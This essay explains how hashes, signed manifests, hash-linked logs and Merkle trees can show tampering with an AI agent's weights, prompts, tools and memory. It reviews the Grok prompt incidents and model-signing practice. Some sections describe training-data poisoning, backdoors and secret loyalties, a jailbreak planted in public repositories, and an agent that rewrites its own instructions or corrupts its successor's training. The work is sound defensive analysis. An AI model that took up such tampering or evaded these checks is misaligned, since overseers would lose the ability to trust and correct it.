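# Cryptographic Provenance and Tamper Evidence for the Values and Configuration of AI Agents

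## What hashes, signatures and linked logs can show about an agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. It can search files, send messages, run code or spend money, often for hours without a person watching each step. Its builders usually write down how it should behave and choose many smaller settings, such as which tools it may call. Cryptographic provenance for an agent is a record of the original texts and settings, who put them there and how they have changed since, kept in a form that lets others detect later alterations.

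These methods are much older than language models. Software companies sign their releases, and web browsers rely on public logs of security certificates. Linking records by their hashes goes back to a 1991 paper on time-stamping documents. An agent is harder to record than a document because what governs its conduct is stored in several places, some of which change every day.

### Where the values are

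The obvious place to start is the values statement, the written text meant to govern the agent's conduct. Developers call it a constitution, a charter, a policy layer or a model spec. Some agents receive this text every time they start. For others, the developer used it only in training, and no copy is present when the agent runs.

The operator, the party that runs the agent, adds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before every conversation. This prompt can narrow or contradict the values statement. The tool list names the functions the agent may call and describes each one in ordinary prose, which the model also reads. Someone who adds "no confirmation needed" to the description of a payment tool may therefore change the agent's conduct without touching its instructions. Stored memory carries a similar risk, because the agent writes notes in one session and reads them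 in the next. A note that the finance team has waived approvals can act as an instruction from then on.

The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produced. They contain whatever dispositions the model has learned, but in a form that nobody can read as sentences.

The agent's configuration consists of all of these, plus its permissions and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Cryptographic tools treat every part as a string of bytes, but the parts differ in how often they change for legitimate reasons. Weights may stay the same for months, while memory may change every few minutes. A single hash or signature covering the whole agent would no longer match after the first legitimate change. Logs are of interest because they can record legitimate changes and still expose the others.

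### Fingerprints, signatures and dates

A developer may want to be able to prove, a year from now, what an agent's configuration was today. The simplest plan is to give an archive a full copy. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, identified four problems with this plan. The archive can read the documents, it may lose or garble its copy, and nothing stops it from conspiring with a client to certify a false date. Longer documents also take more time to send and more space to store.

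A hash function solves the privacy and cost problems. It is a function h that turns a string of bits of any length into a string of fixed length. It must be easy to compute, and it must be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different strings x and x′ for which h(x) = h(x′). With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the output is 32 bytes long whether the input is a one-line prompt or a file of weights that fills several disks, and changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output. The developer sends the archive only the hash, so the prompt stays secret. If a dispute arises, the developer produces the file, and anyone can recompute its hash and compare it with the archived one. A developer who has lost the file can't prove what it contained, because the contents can't be recovered from the hash.

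This use of hashes assumes that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, which is called a collision. A weaker property would stop an outsider from finding a substitute for an honest developer's values statement, but the developer may be dishonest. A developer who could make collisions might write a mild values statement and a harsh one with the same hash, register the mild one publicly and install the harsh one. Haber and Stornetta recognized the general problem that a signer has every reason to follow the rules of a signature scheme, whereas someone who wants a false timestamp may gain by breaking them.

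They also noted that a collision alone isn't much use to an attacker, because both strings have to mean something. They estimated that at most about one in 128^N of the possible N-byte strings is acceptable English. This gives some protection to a values statement or a prompt, but hardly any to weights, because someone could alter the last digits of many numbers and still have a working model.

A digital signature can show who made a record and whether a copy has been changed. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A signing procedure combines the private key with the message (in practice, with its hash) to produce a short value, the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. If the message has changed, the check fails. This assumes that nobody can compute a valid signature without the private key, that the signer has kept that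 key private, and that the public key belongs to the supposed signer. A signature also remains valid after the record it covers has been replaced. An operator could replace this month's system prompt with the one from March, and the March signature would still pass the check.

Establishing the date requires a trusted timestamp. Under the internet standard *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), a third party called a time-stamp authority attaches the time to the data's hash and signs the two together, which provides evidence that the data existed before that time. The authority must be trusted because it could sign a false date, and neither the hash nor the signature would reveal it.

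### The same content must give the same bytes

A hash function works on bytes, while a configuration is a set of names and values that a program holds in memory and writes out as bytes when needed, commonly in a text format called JSON. JSON allows two programs to write the same settings with the names in a different order, with or without spaces, or with the temperature as 0.7 or 0.70. The two files would mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a check that compares them would raise a false alarm, and staff who see enough false alarms stop reading them.

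*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one permitted way to write each JSON object. It removes spaces between elements, sorts names at every level of nesting, gives each number a single form (4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30), and encodes the result in UTF-8. It keeps list items in their original order, so listing the same tools in a different order produces a different hash. That is probably right for an agent, since the model reads the tools in the order listed.

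Numbers still have to fit a standard computer format of limited precision, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rounding could therefore make two long identifiers equal, which is why Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings. They also don't standardize the different ways Unicode can encode an accented letter. If a text editor changes one encoding to another, a values statement can look the same on screen but fail the check.

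The opposite error, in which different contents give the same bytes, is worse. Suppose a program hashes an agent's limits by running the digits together. A spending limit of 20 dollars followed by a limit of 1150 steps gives 201150, and so does a spending limit of 201 dollars followed by a limit of 150 steps. Both configurations get the same hash, even if the hash function is sound, because the encoding removed the difference between them. Professional designs contain mistakes of this kind too. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and found eight that fail at their stated parameters or claims. Variable-length encodings without boundaries between the fields were among the recurring causes.

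### A log with four entries

The remaining threat is an archive that conspires with its client to misdate a document. Haber and Stornetta modelled their solution on the laboratory notebook, which has numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks. Their time-stamping service numbers the requests it receives and issues a certificate for each, containing the time, the client's identity, the document's hash and linking information. The linking information repeats the details of the previous request and adds a hash of the previous certificate's own linking information. The service can't postdate a document, because the certificate would have to contain information from requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't backdate one either, because the document's hash would have to appear in certificates that other clients already hold.

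Without the names and dates, the rule is

r_i = H(r_{i-1}, data_i)

where data_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash function, r_i is the hash that stands for the log up to that point, and r_0 is an agreed starting value. A list of records built in this way is a hash-linked log. Its security depends, as Haber and Stornetta put it in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. In other words, somebody has to be holding a genuine r_i to compare with.

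Take a purchasing assistant whose log has four entries:

- r_1 = H(r_0, creation): a manifest, which lists the hashes of the weights, values statement, system prompt, tool list and settings
- r_2 = H(r_1, tool added): the operator gives the agent a calendar
- r_3 = H(r_2, prompt revised): the hash of the new system prompt
- r_4 = H(r_3, memory saved): the hash of the agent's first notes

The log stores each entry's content next to its r_i, and an auditor keeps a copy of r_4 elsewhere. An intruder then edits entry two to make it look as if the operator added a payment tool instead of a calendar. Which check fails depends on how much else the intruder rewrites.

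| What the intruder rewrites | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Stored r_4 against the auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of entry 2 | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| The same, and r_2 | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| The same, and r_2 and r_3 | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| The same, and r_2, r_3 and r_4 | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

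If the intruder changes only the content of entry two, H(r_1, tool added) no longer equals the stored r_2. The intruder can replace r_2 with the new value, but the operator computed r_3 from the old one, so the mismatch moves to entry three. If the intruder recomputes every later hash too, the log becomes consistent with itself, but its last hash differs from the one the auditor has. Without that outside copy, the change would be undetectable, which is why a keeper who rewrites the whole log is a problem. The intruder could instead look for a false entry two that hashes to the genuine r_2, but the assumption about collisions rules out finding one.

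For a quicker check, an auditor can ignore the stored hashes, recompute everything from r_0 and compare the result with the saved r_4. This catches the edit in all four cases but doesn't locate it. If the intruder deletes entry four, the remaining three still form a valid log. To detect entries cut from the end, the auditor should keep a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the number of entries and the latest hash.

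A serious log both links and signs its entries. The links expose removal and reordering, and the signatures establish who wrote each entry. Separate signatures could not replace the links, because if someone deleted the second of four signed entries, the other three signatures would still verify.

Haber and Stornetta point out that a timestamp normally shows only that a document was not back-dated. The document may have existed for years before anyone stamped it. If stamping is part of creating the document, the timestamp also shows that the document is no older than its date. The program that assembles an agent's configuration should therefore write the creation record in the same step. Haber and Stornetta call documents "tamper-unpredictable" when nobody could know at the time which of them would later prove embarrassing, or how. A company that routinely logs every document records the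 damaging ones before it has a motive to alter them. Most prompt revisions are surely tamper-unpredictable in this sense, because the one that matters after an accident looked like any other when it was made.

### Trees for long logs

A hash chain takes longer to check as it grows. An agent that saves notes all day may have a million entries within a year or two, and checking one against a distant trusted hash could mean recomputing the hash of every entry in between. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) showed how to cut the work for N entries from N steps to about log₂ N by arranging the hashes in a tree, as Ralph Merkle had done earlier for directories of public keys.

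Suppose the purchasing assistant's log grows to eight entries. The log's keeper hashes each entry to get h_1 to h_8, hashes these in pairs to get h_12, h_34, h_56 and h_78, hashes those in pairs to get h_1234 and h_5678, and hashes that last pair to get a single root. To prove to someone who holds only the root that "tool added" is entry two, the keeper supplies the entry and the hashes h_1, h_34 and h_5678. The checker hashes the entry to get h_2, hashes that with h_1 to get h_12, hashes that with h_34 to get h_1234, and hashes that with h_5678. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log at that position. The checker never sees the other seven entries, some of which may be private.

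Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Again, the proof is reliable only if nobody can find collisions and the checker has obtained a genuine root.

The best-known logs of this type record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify the tree for these logs in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the mechanism would work for any binary data. Before hashing, they put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could join two hashes from the middle of the tree, present them as an entry, and still arrive at the correct root. Rekor, a public log of software signatures, uses the same style of tree, according to documentation on docs.rs.

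Laurie and colleagues also define a proof that a log has only grown. Suppose someone kept the root from when the assistant's log had four entries and now receives the root for eight. To check the new root against the old one, they need one more hash, h_5678. If combining it with the old root gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of n entries, such a proof contains at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

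Chains remained useful alongside trees. Bayer and colleagues thought linear linking was the most straightforward way to establish the exact order of entries, and they imagined companies chaining their own records and sending the last hash of each period to a shared tree. The tree's root could be printed in a newspaper advertisement and later stored on library microfilm, beyond the reach of anyone who wanted to alter it.

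### When an assumption gives way

These assumptions concern what nobody can compute, and some of them became less safe in 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families behind most digital signatures. According to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that their researchers found the weaknesses but have not named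 the algorithms. Both companies say that the US government's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

Post-quantum signature schemes can also have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK. The attack affects no system in production.

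If the signatures in an agent's log fail, an attacker can forge new entries in the operator's name, but the order and dating of old entries survive because the links that constrain their timing don't depend on signatures. A broken hash function is more serious because it calls every earlier timestamp into question. Haber and Stornetta contrast this with electronic payments, where transfers made before the break remain valid.

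The remedy is to renew the evidence in time, using the new method to stamp the document and its old certificate together. The 1991 paper mistakenly advised stamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues pointed out a year later that this fails if someone can find collisions in the old hash function, since the old certificate would then match a forged document as well as the real one. An operator who wants a creation record to outlive its hash function must therefore keep the original weights and prompts, and hash them again with the new function before the old one is broken.

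### Detecting a change and preventing one

The mechanisms described so far don't prevent changes. An intruder with access to the server can overwrite the system prompt, and the agent will follow the new prompt until somebody runs the check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for website certificates. Their logs let the people affected find out about a bad certificate but don't prevent an authority from issuing one. The specification doesn't cover what those people do next.

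The value of tamper evidence depends on who checks it and how often. If an auditor compares hashes once a day, a purchasing assistant with an altered prompt can spend money for up to a day, and the check will not recover it. The program that starts the agent can also compare every file with the manifest before each run and refuse to start the agent if any differ. This stops some altered agents from running, but it checks only at startup and works only if the intruder hasn't also altered the starting program. Preventing the tampering itself requires restricted access rights, locked storage and separation of duties. A log is useful mainly when those have failed, or when the person with the access rights is under suspicion.

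### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A hash that matches and a signature that checks tempt people to conclude more than they should. At least four different claims are in play:

- The text is unchanged since somebody signed it.
- The running system is the one that they signed.
- The weights embody the text.
- The text is good.

Signatures and hashes alone can show only that the text is unchanged. They can't show that the agent is using that text, because the auditor hashes a file on disk and the agent may have loaded a different one. An operator could also leave the signed prompt unchanged on disk and add a paragraph before it reaches the model. Showing what the agent is running takes something like remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software that a machine loaded.

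Hashes and signatures cannot show that a model's weights reflect its values statement. A manifest can list the hashes of both under a single signature, but this shows only that somebody listed them together. The developer may have trained the model on that text with great success, with little success, or on a different text entirely, and the hashes would be valid in every case. They also cannot show whether the text is good, since a values statement that told an agent to deceive its users could be hashed, signed and linked in the same way as one that forbade it.

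## Who might change an agent's values, and at what point

A signature exposes a change only when the person who made the change can't sign the new version. So it matters which parts of the agent an adversary can reach, and which keys they hold. In a simple arrangement, the developer signs the weights and the values statement at release with one key, and the operator signs the system prompt, tool list, permissions and later log entries with another. The creation record carries both signatures.

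### Outsiders and intruders

Someone who tampers with files in transit to the operator needs the least access. Operators often download open models from public sites, and anyone who controls a mirror of one can replace the weights with a version trained to misbehave. This attacker holds neither key, and the hash of the substitute won't match the signed manifest. The operator can therefore detect the swap from a creation record, provided they run the check and didn't get the developer's public key from the same mirror.

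An intruder on the machine running the agent can edit the system prompt, reword a tool description, plant notes in its memory or load different weights. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that swapping the weights at this stage bypasses every defence that works on training data. He recommends regularly comparing the deployed weights with a reference hash. The comparison should run on a machine that the intruder doesn't control.

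The developer's key should be kept off this machine. The operator's key may well be on it, because the program that logs each new memory note has to sign notes without a person present. An intruder who can use that program can get a false note signed. The creation record would still expose changes to the weights, values statement and original prompt, but the false note would look like any other. Giving the memory program a separate key limits the damage, since the machine could then sign notes but not approve a new prompt.

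### Employees and the Grok incidents

An employee of the developer may already have the access needed to change an agent's values. An engineer may be allowed to send a new prompt to the live system, and a researcher may be allowed to edit training data. Few employees hold a signing key, but many can use one indirectly, because a release system may sign whatever staff submit to it.

The best-documented cases of employees changing a system's instructions without permission concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok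 blocks results*), and called it "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*).

xAI removed the line after users complained, and Babuschkin said that the system was working as it should. There is something to this, since xAI let users see Grok's prompt and they caught the change. But one person had been able to alter the live prompt alone, and the discovery depended on somebody happening to look.

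The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary or the names of a streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that this person circumvented xAI's existing code review process for prompt changes, and that xAI didn't name them.

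The exact wording of the instruction is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces a text that tells Grok to accept the narrative as real and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". The text came from Grok itself and may be fabricated. The essay also mentions a suggestion that the instruction entered through a peripheral tool and was never in the prompt.

xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

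A creation record alone would not have distinguished either change from a routine revision, since any revision makes the prompt differ from the original. To identify unauthorized revisions, the log needs a second person's signature on each new prompt, and the program that loads prompts has to reject any prompt without one. This check would have blocked the February change, if Babuschkin's account is right. It is less clear whether it would have blocked the May change, because someone able to get around code review might also have been able to switch off the signature check.

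### The operator, and what a published prompt shows

The operator holds the second signing key, so when it rewrites the system prompt, the new version carries a valid signature. It also controls the machine and usually keeps the log. If a different company developed the model, that company's signature still protects the weights and the values statement, as long as somebody other than the operator can check them. xAI both develops and operates Grok, so no outside signature limits what it can change.

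Outsiders can hold an operator to a prompt it has published. GitHub stores files with a program called Git, which keeps saved versions, or commits, in a hash-linked log. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that users had made about 500 copies of its prompt repository, and any of these could reveal that the repository's history had been rewritten. Commit dates are less reliable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, had an AI agent turn Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history with made-up commit dates that matched the publication dates. He did this openly and for convenience, but anyone can do the same to mislead.

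A public prompt can expose changes that the operator makes deliberately. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users who read the new text accused the company of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Because xAI had authorized the change, every signature would have been valid. The public learned of it by reading the prompt.

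Publishing an agent's instructions does not always reveal changes to them. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed text to Grok, which brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Although xAI had promised constant monitoring, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced the behaviour to several lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line did not appear in the published prompt history.

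If xAI's explanation is right, anyone who looked for the cause in the repository was reading the wrong text. Hashing the published file wouldn't have helped, because nobody had altered it. A useful check would need to hash the complete text as it reaches the model, after every other program has added its part. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically with each deployment. Automatic updates would prevent honest lapses, but a dishonest operator could still send one text to GitHub and another to the model.

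AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, thinks ordinary law mostly deals with this dishonest operator. The group argues that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in a cookie, but most don't because regulators, investors and customers punish explicit lies harshly. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee who knew of a secret prompt could report it. These are reasonable measures against deliberate fraud at a company with many employees. As far as anyone knows, nobody lied in the July failure, so they wouldn't have caught it.

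The group concedes that a company could also train the behaviour into the weights instead of putting it in the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a possible example. In tests from April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment of output probabilities. But Grok also draws on live search results, which may have changed by then, so the tests don't establish the cause.

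A prompt is only an instruction, even when it is complete and accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* argues that auditors favour prompts because they are easier to read than weights or training data, and that a safety assessment has to examine what the system does.

xAI did not keep the repository current. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited the company with regular releases. xAI's GitHub page gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, although the company updated other repositories on the page as late as 10 September 2026. By then xAI had become part of SpaceX and released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, according to the list of announcements published with SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). Either these models ran on prompts from the previous November, or the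 public copy no longer matched what was running. The second seems much more likely.

In July 2026 the company did release the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the prompts. Willison (2026) noted that the code arrived as a single commit, so readers can see the prompts but not how they developed.

Apart from Anthropic, other companies publish less than xAI once did. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. In April 2026, Willison called it the only major lab to publish prompts for its chat products. The published prompts don't cover other companies' use of Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, and in 2025 they also left out the descriptions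 of Claude's tools.

### Changes made before anyone signs

A state with access to the training pipeline can change an agent's values before the developer has anything to sign. Its intelligence service might recruit an employee, break into the developer's network, or plant text on public websites that the developer will later collect as training data. The developer then signs the compromised model in good faith, and every detail in the creation record is accurate.

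Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS, argue that governments and companies have neglected this danger. Information security traditionally aims for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companies already work on availability because outages cost money. The research organization RAND has published a detailed framework for confidentiality in a report on preventing the theft of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity has no equivalent. They define it as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a chief executive who has the authority to change a model but does so secretly still violates its integrity.

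Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack. Sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient, and ordinary performance tests can usually reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it comes in three forms. A systematic political bias is the easiest to find, because it shows up whenever evaluators ask about politics. A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a phrase or a sign that the model is working on government code. They worry most about a secret loyalty, where the model advances someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

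The main route for all of these is poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, that is about 287,000 tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model of 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens and filters out 99.9% of the poison. An attacker would then have to plant about 287 million tokens, which is less than 0.0003% of the data. This assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in that research. The attacker also can't be sure that the developer will select the planted text, or that later training won't undo its effect.

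The evidence from real attacks is less firm. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that let users bypass the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. In an earlier essay, Banerjee instead wrote that Pliny's many posts on X had accidentally created a backdoor in Grok 4. At the time, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. Either case would show that public text can create a backdoor, but neither involved a state or a secret loyalty.

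Hashes can help a little against poisoning. If a developer hashes its datasets when it collects them, nobody can later add documents or remove evidence of poisoning undetected. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof dataset could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of compute, and the developer might need to know what misbehaviour to look for. The weights are harder to protect during training because they change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Saving a full record of each step would take an enormous amount of storage.

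Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should test the security of AI companies by trying to break in, while specialist firms try to poison models on separate test systems.
- The standards agency NIST should write voluntary security standards at three levels, from criminal groups and disgruntled employees with budgets of up to $1 million to state operations costing close to $1 billion.
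- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that do so.
- Government research agencies should fund three programmes, on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts.

The proposed standards would come closest to solving the problem with Grok's prompts. They would cover ways to prove to users which model and system prompt they are dealing with, and that the developer trained the model on a particular values statement. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to authorize each deployment and a log to record who approved it. They acknowledge that senior leaders can often override security controls, so these measures would constrain a junior engineer more than a chief executive.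 All four recommendations depend on the US government, which a customer in another country might consider an adversary.

### The agent itself

An agent with permission to write files can change its own configuration. Some agents are designed to do this. In September 2026, SpaceXSI announced that Grok Build writes notes in the background about conventions and decisions and reads them when the user returns to a project. If the agent can also write to the folder that holds its system prompt, it can rewrite its instructions.

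In the simple arrangement, the agent has no key of its own, but it runs on the operator's machine and may be able to call the program that signs log entries. If it can, it is in a similar position to the intruder who has gained access to that machine. The creation record exposes any edit to the original prompt or tool list, but a signed note shows only that the agent wrote it. The operator can prevent much of this by making the original files read-only and blocking the agent's access to the signing program.

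Banerjee and Aarne consider a more serious possibility, that an agent with unintended goals tampers with the training of its successor. They note that AI companies want their models to automate AI research, which would give such an agent many opportunities. If it succeeded, the successor's creation record would be accurate but would not show the tampering, as with a model that a state had poisoned.

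### What a creation record detects

The table assumes that the developer and the operator hold separate keys, and that someone compares the agent's current files with its creation record.

| Adversary | What they can alter | Keys they can use | What a creation record detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who swaps files in distribution | Weights or any other file the operator downloads | None | Any substitution, if the operator has the developer's genuine public key |
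| Intruder on the running machine | Prompt, tools, memory, weights and the checking program | The operator's, if it is on the machine | Changes to the original files, if the check runs elsewhere, but not false memories |
| Employee of the developer | Prompts, weights or training data, depending on the job | Often the developer's, through the release system | Changes after signing, though it can't separate unauthorized ones without a second person's signature |
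| Operator | Everything on its own machines, and usually the log | The operator's | Changes to files that outsiders can inspect, but not text added as the agent runs |
| State with access to the training pipeline | Training data, and through it the weights | None needed | Nothing, because the developer signs the altered model |
| The agent itself | Memory and any other file it may write | The operator's, if it can call the signing program | Changes to the original files, but not harmful notes in memory |

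## The view that every part of an agent should be signed and recorded

A creation record can expose a swapped file only if somebody signed the original. Engineers who work on software supply chains, the routes that programs take from their authors to the machines that run them, therefore want AI developers to routinely sign everything, including weights, prompts, tools and test results. They argue that signing software is free and already works, that signing costs very little compared with training or running a model, and that a substituted file fails a check that needs no human judgement.

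Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues that signatures can catch attacks that stored hashes miss. A stored hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone stored the hash. If an attacker replaced a model on a mirror on Monday and an operator first downloaded it on Tuesday, the operator would store the hash of the attacker's version, and every later hash check would pass. A check of the developer's signature would have failed on Tuesday. Nesbitt describes being told four or five times in a month that hashes are enough, because the connection to the download site is already encrypted and the installer already compares the file with a stored hash. He admits that on an ordinary day the benefit of signing is almost invisible.

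Supporters also want developers to sign claims about their models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), whose editors work for Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, describes claims that give a model's hash, name the process and data used to produce the model, or state a property such as a test score. Users decide whose claims to trust, and can stop trusting anyone who signs a false one. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, auditors can look up every model whose signed claims list it. A developer could still sign a false claim about its training data, but would have trouble later denying that it made the claim.

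### How to sign a model

The coalition recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published by the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. It noted that the team that trains a large model usually isn't the team that deploys it, and that nothing on the public model sites showed whether an uploaded model was the one its developer had intended. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format in June.

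Suppose a developer is releasing a folder of an agent's weights, settings, system prompt and values statement. The signing program first hashes each file separately, so it can process several files at once and users can check only the files they need. It then writes the hashes into a manifest in canonical form.

One signature covers the whole manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's system prompt, and every signature would still be valid. The signature is stored in a separate file alongside the others, so nobody has to repackage the model.

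The developer can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can use it until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, offers keys that are valid for about ten minutes. The signer, which may be a person or an automated training job, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this account to a new key, which the signer uses once and discards.

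The signature and certificate then go into Sigstore's public log, which returns a short proof that it contains them. With this proof, a user can confirm years later that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. An insider with access to the right account could still produce a valid signature, and the company would find out only if somebody there was watching the log for unexpected entries. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name.

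To verify the model, a user gives the program the folder, the signature and the expected signer's identity. The program checks the signature and the identity, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The user has to name the signer because anyone with an account can get a valid signature on anything. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running the check after the download and again just before the model loads, which leaves an intruder little time to swap the files after the last check. Like any signature check, it would still accept an old release.

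Signing software can itself have flaws. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, an attacker with one stolen login token could have forged Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key under which a single fixed signature is valid for every message. Because that signature never changes, a timestamp from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid would keep working for new files. Chainguard found the flaw with its own AI scanning tool and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, but anyone who hasn't updated their verification software may still be exposed.

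Sound cryptography does not stop someone from using a stolen login. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry signs whatever its users upload, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing what it publishes. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OMS signature. NVIDIA also signs agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. The main file in each folder consists of written instructions, so this is probably the closest that current practice comes to signing the text that governs an agent's conduct.

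NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it, and warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." By default, signature verification fails if someone has added a file to the skill's folder. Users can turn off this safeguard with a single option, but an intruder could then add a second set of instructions without invalidating the signature.

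Other companies have been more tentative. Google worked with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs each model under the uploader's account during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls the work an experiment. According to *Model Transparency*, Red Hat offers the signing tool as a technology preview. Red Hat also ships a component that checks a model's signature before the model starts on a company's servers. Automatic checks of this kind seem to be uncommon, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement when a server downloads a model remains manual.

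Publishers also tend to sign too little. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates, the text and code that wrap a user's message before it reaches the model. Many projects sign the weights but not the templates, because developers expect to keep editing the templates. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. This supports the view that every part needs a signature, but people resist it because every edit to a template would then require a new one.

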